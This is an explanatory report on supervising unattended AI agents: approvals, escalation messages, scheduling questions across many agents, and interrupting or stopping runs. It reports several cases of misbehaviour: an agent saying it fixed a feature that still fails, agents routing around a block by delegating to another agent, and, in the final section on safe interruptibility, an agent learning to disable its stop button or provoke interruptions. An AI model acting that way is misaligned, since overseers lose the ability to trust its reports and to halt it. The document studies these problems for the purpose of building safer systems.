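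When nobody answers, an agent can fall back on a reversible action it already has permission to take, so it doesn't have to treat silence as consent. If the manager has already allowed the agent to archive records, it may archive them whether or not anybody answers its question about deletion. If the manager disagrees on Monday, someone can restore the records.

Anthropic applies a similar distinction to web pages that Claude publishes during scheduled tasks in a mode called Accept edits. When the schedule starts the run, Claude can usually publish a new page without asking, because only the user can see it until they share it. Claude needs approval to update a page that is already public, or one whose viewers would automatically see the new version. Even if the old text is later restored, people may already have read the update.

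Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as with the customer's discount that expires on Saturday. The manager can explicitly authorize a specific action before leaving, such as extending that discount by one week if no answer comes by noon. The approval then comes from the manager's earlier decision, and the deadline only determines when it takes effect. The platform has to record this as a permission, because a sentence in a saved instruction may not count as consent.

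### Passing the question to someone else

If the manager is away, a colleague may know the answer. CHAP includes a formal handoff for this. In one example, a support team's night shift ends at 3 a.m. and its leader passes three open tickets to the next shift, with a note on each. In one note, the leader warns that an agent's draft quotes an outdated shipping policy and that nobody should approve it as it stands. The system reassigns the tickets once the new shift accepts them.

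Without the acceptance step, each person may assume the other is dealing with the question. CHAP also lets a person abstain and records this separately from silence. If a colleague in accounting replies that only the sales manager can decide, the agent can try someone else at once instead of waiting for the deadline.

Passing a question on is safe if the second person has the knowledge and authority to answer it. A colleague with database access may be able to approve a deletion in the software without having the authority to make that decision for the company. They may also lack context, so the agent should send them the relevant records along with the manager's name and the yes-or-no question. To avoid getting different answers from the two people, the agent can tell the manager that it has passed the question on and close the original question once the colleague has answered.

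### Ending the run

In March, Anthropic said that a *headless* Claude Code run, which has no screen on which to ask the user, stopped after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic called this limit a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want. Under the current rule, a headless run that reaches the limit continues with the action blocked.

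A fixed limit on blocks is a problem for very long runs. At the classifier's 0.4% false-block rate, a run that does nothing wrong will reach 20 blocks after an average of about 5,000 actions.

Ending the run makes sense when the task seems mistaken, when the agent shows signs of being compromised, or when it can't do any more work without an answer and has nobody to ask. But stopping may leave the work half done, and without a report, the user finds only a partly changed database. If the task is recurring, the next run may fail at the same place. Before it stops, an agent should therefore bring the data to a consistent state, if it still has the access and authority, and list what it did and didn't finish.

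### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), models should act sensibly when they only partly understand what a user wants. In an example that resembles a reversible default, a model comparing job offers may use a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows the user this assumption and lets them correct it.

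The Spec is stricter about decisions that belong to the user. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage that prohibits the model from treating its prediction of what a user will decide as a decision the user has already made. Under that rule, an agent that is 99% sure the manager will approve still doesn't have approval. The Spec also bars models from using delegation to get around restrictions, so an agent waiting for permission shouldn't have another agent carry out the action.

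In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20. The model notices that the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy in an earlier order. It should find a dish and, before ordering, ask whether to add a note about the allergy. The Spec rejects both ordering without the note and adding it without asking. Mowshowitz agrees with the general point but finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts. The example ends with the question, so it doesn't settle what the model should do if the user never replies. Not ordering is presumably the safest choice, though the user wouldn't get the meal.

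Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action, whereas the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. The constitution's approach leaves more to Claude's judgment, but Anthropic's product documentation also contains specific rules for unattended work. For example, approval for one action doesn't cover similar ones, and Claude shouldn't try to work around a block.

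The two companies broadly agree that an agent can often continue with incomplete information but can't supply a missing approval itself. Both also say that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. It is therefore safer for the platform's software to block irreversible actions until someone approves them, regardless of the model's reasoning.

### Approvals that go out of date

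An answer can arrive after the facts have changed. On Friday, the agent asks to delete a leftover record for a customer, Harlow Ltd. On Saturday, Harlow places an order online, and the order attaches to that record. On Monday, the manager reads Friday's message and approves the deletion. The approval is genuine, but the manager gave it for a record with no recent orders, and the record now has one.

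Before a reply can resume a run, Nexus checks who sent it, whether the question is still open, whether the question has expired and whether the answer is one of the permitted choices. These checks would block replies from strangers and very late replies. They wouldn't detect Harlow's order, because the order changed the customer database and not the question.

One remedy is to tie each approval to an exact version of what was approved. In a CHAP example, a client's new marketing chief disputes a tagline that their predecessor approved months earlier. The approval contains a *hash*, a short code computed from the approved file. If anybody changes the file, the hash no longer matches, so both sides can tell which version the client accepted. For a customer record, the request could include a version number or the time of the last change. The agent would read the record again on Monday, notice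 that it had changed, and ask again.

An agent that has asked to delete a duplicate record shouldn't ask again after every change to the data. A corrected phone number doesn't affect whether the duplicate is safe to delete, and in a busy database the agent might never finish. The agent should state in its request which facts the decision depends on, such as there being no open orders, and check them before it acts.

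The record can still change between the check and the deletion. Richard's connection to a to-do list service checks for changes before it writes, and Chen acknowledges that this gap remains. Closing the gap requires help from the outside service. Some databases accept a conditional command, such as "delete this record only if it is still version 17", and carry out the check and the deletion as a single step.

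Permission can also go out of date. In six Nexus tests, the researchers withdrew an agent's permission after it had read some data but before it wrote anything, and the platform blocked the write each time. In six matching tests, the agent kept its permission and finished the job. A platform that checked permission only at the start of the run would have allowed all 12 writes.

### Resuming without repeating an action

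A task in Richard that needs something from the user enters a "waiting for input" state, then returns to the queue for another attempt once the user supplies it. In a controlled test with a simple scripted program in place of the AI model, the second attempt used the updated request, and its result was still available after Chen closed and reopened the storage. Neither of two live programming tasks showed a real agent resuming successfully, because one failed when the model service stopped responding and a test script cancelled the other after more than 12 minutes.

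A second attempt, like a restart after a crash, can repeat what the first already did. Suppose a customer has two records, one with $200 in account credit and one with $50, and a merge adds the $50 to the $200 record. The customer then has $250 in credit, but if a second attempt adds the $50 again, the total becomes $300.

Nexus reduces this risk with a journal. Each action gets a permanent identifier, and the program saves the result under it. When a run resumes, it reuses saved results instead of repeating those actions. In a controlled test, each interrupted task added the same text to a file six extra times without the journal and no extra times with it. The journal made runs without any failure take an average of 0.93 seconds longer.

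If the program crashes after an action takes effect but before saving the result, the journal can't show whether the action happened. Nexus then treats the outcome as uncertain and doesn't automatically repeat an action when doing so might be unsafe. If the outside service stores request identifiers, the agent can resend the request with the same identifier and the service will ignore the duplicate. Otherwise the agent has to look for evidence that the action happened, such as a changed account balance, or ask a person. Richard also avoids automatic repeats. After a server restart, it marks tasks that were running as interrupted and keeps their records for someone to examine.

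### The weekend, hour by hour

Suppose the customer database has 300 pairs of possible duplicates. Of these, 260 have matching details, 25 might be separate branches, and 15 have conflicting billing addresses. The agent may merge and archive records but needs approval to delete them. The database allows at most ten merges an hour. Before leaving, the manager names a colleague in IT who can renew the agent's login and one in accounting who can answer questions about addresses.

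| Time | What happens | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6:30 p.m. | The agent finishes reading the records. | It sends the manager three questions: whether the 25 pairs are branches, which of the 15 pairs' addresses are right, and whether it may delete the 260 leftovers. Each states what will happen without an answer. |
| Friday, 7 p.m. | No reply has come. | It starts merging the 260 clear pairs, archives the leftovers and keeps copies of the originals. |
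| Saturday, noon | After 170 merges, the login expires while the agent is waiting for the database to confirm the 171st. | It marks that merge as uncertain and asks the IT colleague to sign in again. |
| Saturday, 3 p.m. | The colleague renews the login. | It checks the 171st pair, finds that the merge went through, and continues with the 172nd. |
| Saturday, midnight | All 260 clear pairs are done. | It has no independent work left and waits. |
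| Sunday, 1 p.m. | The manager still hasn't replied, and invoices go out at 8 p.m. | It sends the 15 address conflicts to the accounting colleague. |
| Sunday, 7 p.m. | The colleague has settled nine conflicts and abstained on six. | It has merged the nine pairs and leaves the other six as they were. |
| Monday, 8:30 a.m. | The manager says the 25 pairs are branches, settles the last six addresses and approves the deletions. | It merges the six pairs and checks the 260 leftovers again. Three have new orders, so it deletes 257 and asks about those three. |

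The default for the six unresolved addresses can still do harm. If an old address was already in use, another invoice went there on Sunday night. That would have happened without the agent, but a wrong guess by the agent could have redirected an invoice that was going to the right place.

If the agent had asked its questions on Friday and waited, it would have merged nothing by Monday morning. Ending the run on Friday would have had the same result, though the manager might have noticed a failure report sooner than an open question. If the agent had treated silence as approval from noon on Saturday, it would have started deleting the archived leftovers that afternoon. The copies would have preserved their contents, but a new order for one of those customers might have had no record to attach to.

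## Many agents and one person's attention

In the weekend example, the sales manager has one agent and three questions to answer. Someone with ten agents could face dozens of questions. Even if each agent has a good reason to ask, most of them may have to wait while the person answers the others.

### How many agents people supervise

Few people outside AI companies run many agents at once yet. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how many Codex agents people had working at the same time during the week before June 11. About two-thirds of outside users never ran more than one agent at a time, and most of the rest never ran more than two. Among OpenAI staff, only 11% kept to one at a time, and 29% had five or more running at once at some point that week.

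OpenAI's staff know the technology well and can use it without limits, so Johnston and colleagues don't treat them as typical. Heavy use is also concentrated in a small group. The median employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours on June 11, while employees at the 99th percentile accumulated about 71 agent-hours a day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. These runtimes exclude pauses of more than 30 minutes, many of which occur while an agent waits for its user, so they measure how much work people delegate but not how many questions await an answer.

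In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's staff, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) conclude that human attention now limits what the company's agents produce. By August, the agents that employees directed themselves were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person.

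Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* describes the 80% as time spent waiting for new instructions, which presumably includes time after an agent has finished its task as well as time when it is stuck on a question. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent uses little computing power, and the loss depends on what its unfinished work delays.

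According to Hochstein, an employee reading 250 words a minute would need 12 hours to read everything their agents write in a week if they work in marketing and communications, and 43 hours if they work in finance. An engineer or researcher would need 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Someone has to decide which of this output can go unread.

Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call *meta-work*, such as building tools that show what their agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of the study. Some employees have set up an agent to sort requests from their other agents.

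### Why a good rule for one agent fails for ten

Suppose ten agents have each finished the work they can do alone and need one answer from the manager. The manager can answer one question an hour, but is available in only half of all hours. A single agent would wait two hours on average. With ten, the first to get an answer waits two hours on average, the second four and the last twenty, so the average across all ten is eleven hours.

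None of these agents asked a needless question. But an agent that decides alone whether to ask considers only its own delay and the manager's time, not the two hours its question adds to the wait of every agent behind it. If it could find the answer in the company's records instead, all of those agents would move up the queue.

Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score computed from each task separately can always put the right question first, because the best order also depends on which other tasks are waiting. A manager can score each question by its urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere, but starting with the highest score will sometimes mean starting with the wrong question.

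The proof uses an example with three tasks, which could be a contract, a newsletter and a travel booking. The user is always available and answers one question per period. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for the contract, 1 for the newsletter and 0.5 for the booking. The chance that the records contain the missing fact is 75% for the contract, 10% for the newsletter and zero for the booking.

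With only the contract and the newsletter waiting, the user should answer the contract question first, for an expected loss of 6.10 rather than 6.14. Adding the booking makes it better to start with the newsletter (7.36 rather than 7.65), even though the contract and the newsletter haven't changed. While the user deals with the newsletter, the contract agent searches the records and will probably find its answer, so the user can deal with the booking next. If the user starts with the contract, the newsletter and the booking will probably both still need an answer.

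The wrong order adds less than 1% to the loss in the two-task case and about 4% in the three-task case, so a simple ranking can still be useful even though it can't always be right.

### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

Wang and colleagues propose the *Pairwise Coordination Policy*, or PCP, in which one central program decides which questions to send, which one the user should answer next, and whether each agent searches, works or waits. To keep the calculation manageable, it finds exact solutions to small problems with one or two tasks and combines the results.

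In this example, two agents have no independent work left. Each hour of delay carries a penalty of 4 for the customer-records task and 1 for the sales report. The manager is again available in half of all hours. The customer-records agent can search the company's files once, with a penalty of 1.8 and a 20% chance of finding the answer. The sales-report agent can only wait. To keep the numbers simple, the penalties don't include the burden on the manager of reading and answering.

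PCP first calculates the expected loss for each task as if it were the only one that needed the manager. A two-hour wait gives an expected loss of 8 for the customer records and 2 for the report. Searching isn't worthwhile for the customer-records agent alone, because a 20% chance of avoiding a loss of 8 is worth 1.6, which is less than the penalty of 1.8.

Next, it solves the two tasks together. The best joint plan has an expected loss of 11.9, which is 1.9 more than the two separate losses combined. Wang and colleagues call this difference, the loss added when the two tasks compete for one person's attention, the *pairwise price of shared attention*.

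Each hour, the program then compares the possible plans by adding the loss during that hour to the expected loss afterwards:

| Manager | Plan | Loss this hour | Expected loss afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Answer the customer-records question | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Available | Answer the sales-report question | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Away | Both agents wait | 5 | 11.9 | 16.9 |
| Away | The customer-records agent searches | 6.8 | 10 | 16.8 |

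If the manager is available, the customer-records question goes first. If not, the agent should search, although searching wasn't worthwhile when no other agent needed the manager. A successful search now also shortens the sales report's wait by two hours, which brings the total saving to 10. A 20% chance of saving 10 is worth 2.

The program carries out the best plan, observes the result and repeats the comparison an hour later. With more than two tasks, it estimates the future loss by adding the losses for the single tasks to the extra loss each pair causes by sharing a manager. This sum is exact for the ten waiting agents. They would wait 20 hours in total if each had its own manager, and the 45 pairs add two hours each, for a total of 110 hours, or 11 per agent. In other cases the sum is an approximation, because three agents can overload a person even when any two of them could get their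 answers in time.

### How much coordination saves

Wang and colleagues tested PCP on 864 synthetic cases, each with three or four tasks. Its total loss was 0.07% above the minimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. PCP also had a lower loss on average than three common rules: 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task first, 31% lower than asking in random order, and 29% lower than searching once and then asking.

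Most of that advantage comes from planning each task well. Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that plans each task carefully but ignores competition for the user's attention, and PCP improved on it by only 1.1% on average. The gain reached 17.4% in some cases and grew with the number of tasks, from 2.3% with four to 12.1% with 48. Someone with three or four agents may therefore gain little from the pairwise prices if each agent already chooses sensibly when to search and when to ask.

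PCP also had the agents search more and ask less. With 48 tasks, the user answered about five fewer questions than under the policy that ignored competition. But that policy did slightly better than PCP when both were given too low an estimate of the user's availability.

In a further test, language-model agents carried out procurement tasks, four at a time. Each had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver on time, but the instruction didn't state the deadline. The agents could search documents for it or ask a simulated person. When searching was expensive and the person was always available, PCP did no better than always asking. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searching was still expensive, PCP's loss was on average 11% lower than that of either always asking or planning each task alone.

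The 11% saving is an average over only ten sets of tasks, and it varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. It is close to the 9.4% the model predicted. The agents made no mistakes and a script answered every question correctly, so the study tested the scheduling but left out most of what makes a real exchange difficult. The model also leaves out the effort of switching between subjects, so it treats four questions about one database as no easier to answer than four about unrelated projects.

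PCP also requires an estimate of how much harm an hour of delay does to each task, which today's agents don't reliably provide. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared them to children who show "the same level of concern" when they need help opening a juice box as when they have a bleeding finger. Hochstein attributes this to the agents' poor understanding of what the engineer is doing and trying to achieve.

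### What an escalation should say

An agent can't tell whether its question matters more than others it hasn't seen. But if it states what will happen if nobody answers by a certain time, a person or a coordinating program can compare the questions. Labeling a question "urgent" is less useful because every agent can do the same.

In the customer database, the agent has found 25 pairs of records that might be separate branches. A poor message to the manager might read:

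> Hi! I've run into a problem with some of the duplicates and need your input before I can continue. How should I handle the ones with different addresses? This is urgent.

The manager can't answer this without opening the run. "The ones with different addresses" could mean the 25 possible branches or the 15 pairs with conflicting billing addresses. The agent says it can't continue, although it has 260 clear pairs left to merge. It doesn't offer any choices or say what it will do if the manager is asleep. A better message would be:

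> Should I merge 25 pairs of customer records that may be separate branches? Each pair has one company name and two addresses. In 22 pairs, both addresses received orders this year, which suggests branches. I found no list of branches to check against. The attached file lists all 25 pairs. You can reply "keep separate", "merge all" or "decide one by one". I'm merging 260 other pairs in the meantime, so this can wait until Monday at 8:30 a.m. If I haven't heard from you by then, I'll keep all 25 separate. You could still merge them later, but merged records would be hard to separate once new orders come in.

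The message opens with the decision, because a phone may show only the first line. It then gives the evidence, the options, the effect of delay, the default action and whether each choice can be undone. The manager can answer in two words, or see that nothing bad will happen before Monday.

The question about the 15 billing addresses has an earlier deadline, so the agent should ask for a reply by 7 p.m. on Sunday and mention the invoices that go out that evening. It should send the two questions in separate messages, because if it combines them and the manager replies "yes", it has to guess which question the reply answers.

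A clear message can still mislead, because the agent chooses which evidence to mention. A manager who reads about the 22 pairs may not think about the other three, though the attached file lets them check. Offering "merge all" also makes it easy to settle 25 decisions with one careless reply, which is a danger for someone who already has approval fatigue. The agent should leave that option out if the answer is likely to vary between pairs.

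### Notifications, inboxes and batched summaries

A notification reaches the user quickly but interrupts them. An inbox collects questions in one place without interrupting the user, but a question can sit there past its deadline if the user doesn't open it in time. A batched summary delivers questions together at a set time.

Batching questions saves attention because the time needed to recover from an interruption doesn't depend on how many questions it contains. Suppose the manager needs five minutes to get back to other work after an interruption and one minute to answer a question. Ten separate notifications take 60 minutes, while one summary with ten questions takes 15. If summaries arrive every four hours, a question waits two hours on average before the manager sees it. This delay does no harm to an agent with plenty of work that doesn't depend on the answer, but it could be too long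 for one whose deadline is an hour away.

Inboxes and summaries have another advantage over phone notifications when an agent can keep looking for the answer after asking. Wang and colleagues recommend that products let agents withdraw questions they have resolved themselves. The agent can remove a question from an inbox, or from a summary that hasn't gone out yet, before anyone spends time on it. Withdrawing a notification after the phone has buzzed doesn't undo the interruption.

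*UX for Agents, Part 2*, a post from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, gives an early description of such an inbox. Its author had built an email assistant that answered simple messages on its own. For harder ones, such as whether to attend a conference, it asked the author on Slack and used the reply to write the email. The author expected a larger system to need something like a customer-support dashboard, showing every place where an agent needed help and the priority of each request.

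The Slack assistant existed, but the dashboard was only an idea, and the post reports no measurements of either. It also doesn't specify who sets the priorities. If the agents do, the dashboard has the juice-box problem too. Sorting by when delay starts to do harm would be a reasonable start, because the user can check a stated deadline against what they know.

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quieter design for tasks that may run for hours while the user gives them a few seconds of attention at a time. A user who returns to a chat has to reread old messages to find out what is going on. The software would instead keep a lasting record of each task's goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history.

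The user can *delegate* a task by setting or revising a goal in ordinary language, *adjust* it with a ready-made control such as a pause button, or *check* it by reading its state without giving an instruction. When the agent needs help, its question stays attached to the task, so the user sees it next to the facts it concerns. The question stays quietly available unless the decision can't wait, in which case the user gets a stronger signal.

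Jin and colleagues built part of this in Orvlet, a prototype for desktop computers. Each active task appears at the edge of the screen as a small label, which fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. If the agent needs information, its question appears there without taking over the keyboard and stays until the user reads or dismisses it.

Jin and colleagues demonstrate Orvlet with a music player, a pair of clocks with a countdown, a software project's GitHub star count and a comparison of two share prices. The demonstrations show that the software can be built, but the team reports no user study, so there is no evidence yet that people notice important questions sooner or are distracted less. In all of these demonstrations, a missed question would do little harm. A question about Sunday's invoices probably shouldn't lose its place on the screen just because the manager glanced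 at it while cooking.

Jin and colleagues leave open, among other problems, how to coordinate questions from several tasks. Grouping the questions reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent decision, and giving one task prominence makes the others easy to overlook.

A mixture of channels makes sense for a manager with ten agents running over a weekend. The question about branches can go in an inbox, and a summary on Saturday morning can list everything still open, sorted by deadline. The expired login warrants a notification to the colleague who can renew it, because all the remaining merges depend on it. The billing addresses should also trigger a notification if nobody has dealt with them by early Sunday afternoon.

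An agent that sorts requests, like the ones some Anthropic employees use, could choose the channel for each question. But if it held back a question by mistake, the manager would never see it. A safer design lets the agent reorder questions and change their channel, but not remove any from the inbox.

The software also shouldn't learn too much from silence. Jin and colleagues warn that a user who ignores a notification doesn't necessarily want to stop receiving them. If the manager ignores three notifications on Saturday because of a family wedding, software that adapts to this might send Sunday's question about the invoices to the inbox, where nobody will read it until Monday.

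## Interrupting, correcting and stopping a run

The sales manager may also need to contact an agent that hasn't asked a question. By 11 a.m. on Saturday, the agent has merged 160 of the 260 clear pairs of customer records. The manager looks at the list on their phone and remembers that several franchise businesses share one office. Some of the pairs are therefore separate customers, and the agent still has 100 pairs to merge.

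### Five kinds of intervention

The manager could answer a question the agent is waiting on, redirect the current work, queue a request for later, pause the run or cancel it. *Nexus* divides a run into *turns*, each covering the agent's work on one accepted request. An answer lets the current turn continue from the question. Redirecting the work, or *steering*, changes the agent's remaining actions in that turn, and a queued request starts a later turn. Pausing and cancelling apply to the whole run.

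| Intervention | What the manager might write | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | "Yes, those two are branches." | The current turn continues with the answer |
| Queued request | "When you finish, list the customers with no email address." | A new turn starts after the current one succeeds |
| Steering | "From now on, skip pairs with different tax numbers." | The agent's remaining actions in this turn change |
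| Pause | "Wait until I've checked the list." | The agent takes no new actions but can resume later |
| Cancel | "End this job." | The run ends |

If the software queues the rule about tax numbers as a request, the agent will merge all 100 remaining pairs before applying it. A queued request may also never start, because Nexus requires the current turn to succeed and then rechecks the agent's access and the price.

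A steering instruction that arrives too late for the current turn doesn't become a queued request, so the manager needs to know whether the agent used it. In Nexus, the agent acknowledges each instruction after applying or rejecting it. If the agent doesn't acknowledge an instruction, the platform may deliver it again. Repeating "skip pairs with different tax numbers" is harmless, but repeating "merge ten more pairs as a trial" could produce 20 merges.

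Chen's Richard prototype handles changes more cautiously. It records a revision while the current attempt continues under the old requirements. When that attempt ends, the user confirms the revision and the agent tries again, so it is clear which requirements produced which result. This suits a task such as writing a report, but in the customer database the agent would finish the wrong merges before applying the correction.

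Richard also has separate controls for ending a conversation, muting speech and cancelling a task, because a user who says "stop" to a voice assistant could mean any of these.

### When a correction takes effect

Steering usually takes effect at a *safe point*, such as the gap between two actions. In Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, a steering message waits for the next safe point, according to *Queue steering*. Claude Code delivers a message as soon as the current tool calls finish, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*.

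The delay therefore depends on how much the agent does in a single call. At ten merges an hour, the manager's correction reaches the agent within six minutes if the agent makes a separate call for each merge. If the agent has started a script that merges the remaining 100 pairs in one call, the correction reaches it at 9 p.m., when the script finishes.

Claude Code users can press a key to send a message immediately, but this doesn't necessarily stop the work. If Claude is running a shell command that can move to the background, the command continues there while Claude reads the message. Claude would learn about the franchises while the script was still merging them, and would then have to stop the script.

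The exact wording of a stop request can also matter. In Claude Code's screen for managing background sessions on the user's own computer, a reply of exactly "/stop" ends a session at once, while "Please stop" joins the queue like any other message, according to Anthropic's *Agent view*. Closing the screen doesn't stop the sessions, and scheduled repeating tasks still start their next round on time.

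### What cancelling can't undo

Cancelling a run prevents later actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. A sent email stays in the recipient's inbox. Refunding a payment is a new transaction that needs its own permission, and someone can restore a deleted record only if a copy exists. Even restoring the record perfectly doesn't reverse what other people did in the meantime, such as shipping an order to the wrong address.

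The current action may also continue after a cancellation request. Suppose the agent sends the database a merge command one second before the manager cancels. The agent's program can stop waiting for a reply, but the database may still carry out the command, so Nexus may not record the cancellation as complete until the tool call returns. Withdrawing the agent's permission can't stop a command already sent either.

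When someone cancels a run, it is safer for the agent to leave the merges in place and list them, so that the manager can decide which to reverse. If a customer placed an order this morning, automatically splitting a merged record could attach that order to the wrong business.

### What a safe stop requires

After a safe stop, the agent and anything it started take no new actions, and the manager can find out what happened to any unfinished actions. The surrounding software should enforce the stop, because a model may misinterpret a request to stop or process it too late.

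Pressing a stop button may only send a request to another company's program. When a user stops an agent in Slack, Slack notifies the app that runs the agent. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event* documentation, the app should then stop the work, clean up, confirm to the user that it has stopped and update the session's status. If an app isn't set up to receive these notifications, its users see a loading indicator that they can't click. For a recurring task, someone also has to turn off the trigger, or the next run will still start.

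The software should classify each interrupted action as done, not done or unknown. Claude Code can lose this information when a user moves a session to the background while a shell command is running. It usually waits about ten seconds and then stops the command. The continuing session has no record that the command started, so Claude may run it again.

A stop also has to reach any *child agents*, which the main agent launched to do part of the work. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), Claude delegated at least one task to a child agent.

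Developers can interrupt Anthropic's hosted agents while they run, according to Anthropic's *Session event stream*. An interruption stops every active agent in the session by default, but developers can also stop just one. In GitHub's Copilot, pressing Esc twice stops only one kind of work at a time. GitHub's *Cancel and roll back* lists a running shell command first, then the current response, then background agents. A user who stops a command this way may therefore leave other agents working.

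Withdrawing the agent's credentials protects against anything the stop missed, since the database will reject commands from a forgotten script. But the agent may still need to check whether its last merge went through, so an administrator should first remove its permission to change records and let it keep reading them until that check is complete. This is easier if the agent has its own service account, because the change won't affect the manager's access.

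Finally, the manager needs a record of what remains. In this case it might read:

> I stopped on Saturday at 11:04 a.m., after merging 160 pairs. The 161st merge was in progress, and I have checked that it went through. I haven't started the other 99 clear pairs. Copies of all 322 original records are in the attached file. I've withdrawn my three questions from Friday and can no longer change the database.

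Software shouldn't make it easy to destroy this evidence when someone stops a run. On Claude Code's screen for background sessions, one keyboard shortcut stops a session, and pressing it again within two seconds deletes the session. Deletion can also remove the separate copy of the project that Claude was editing, including changes not yet committed to version control. The transcript survives, but someone who presses the shortcut twice in a panic could lose work they wanted to inspect.

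### How people interrupt Claude Code

Most of the evidence on how people interrupt agents comes from programmers who stay at the screen. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. In this study, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed as well as better models. The 99.9th percentile declined somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of work.

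Experienced users gave Claude more freedom but also interrupted it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input. They were also unusually heavy users, since the data covers people who signed up after September 19, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February averaged about five a day. The study doesn't show that watching catches more dangerous actions than approving, though it wouldn't have to catch many to do so,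 since the testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons behind 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 turns that ended without one. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
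| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions increased faster than users' interruptions as tasks became more complex. This suggests that Claude has some sense of when it is unsure, although Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

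These sessions were interactive, so they show what is lost when the user leaves. Claude can still stop for any of its own reasons and send a question. But users' two main reasons for interrupting depend on somebody noticing a problem that Claude has missed. A time limit can deal with a stuck command, and Claude Code applies one to background commands in unattended sessions, but it can't give the agent missing information, such as the fact that several franchises share an office.

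Unattended runs also give people fewer chances to check the work. If an agent worked for ten hours in 45-second turns, the user could check the result after each of 800 turns, but a background agent may work for ten hours in a single turn. The 9% rate therefore can't predict how many corrections such a run needs.

A late interruption is still useful if the earlier actions are reversible, and most of them seem to be. Anthropic examined a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, though, a run of 1,000 actions would include about eight irreversible ones.

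### Corrections after the agent has finished

Interruptions account for only a small part of users' corrections. SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues, contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let Claude finish, then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

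In one session, a user asked for a change to a project's introductory file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In another session, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing the feature still didn't work.

The median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, so a correction at the end of a turn usually came before Claude had built much on its mistake. By the end of a long unattended run, Claude may have built much more on it.

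Users were especially likely to interrupt just as Claude finished planning. Presenting the plan was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it made up only 0.1% of all actions. This is another reason to review a background agent's plan before leaving.

Claude asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic found the reverse, but the studies covered different users and may have counted questions differently.

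SWE-chat doesn't represent all programmers. About 16% of its sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool, and it leaves out sessions whose results the user abandoned entirely. The 46% figure is also approximate, because a small language model identified the corrections and its labels matched human judgment in 79 of 100 test cases.

### Safe interruptibility

An agent that learns from experience might learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, so it should learn to go outside. But it rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns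 to stay indoors.

The person only wanted to protect the robot from the rain, but the interruptions changed what it learned about its job. A more capable agent might learn to disable the stop button, or to provoke interruptions if they tended to bring rewards. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, being interrupted doesn't teach it to do either. It should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, while still stopping when somebody does.

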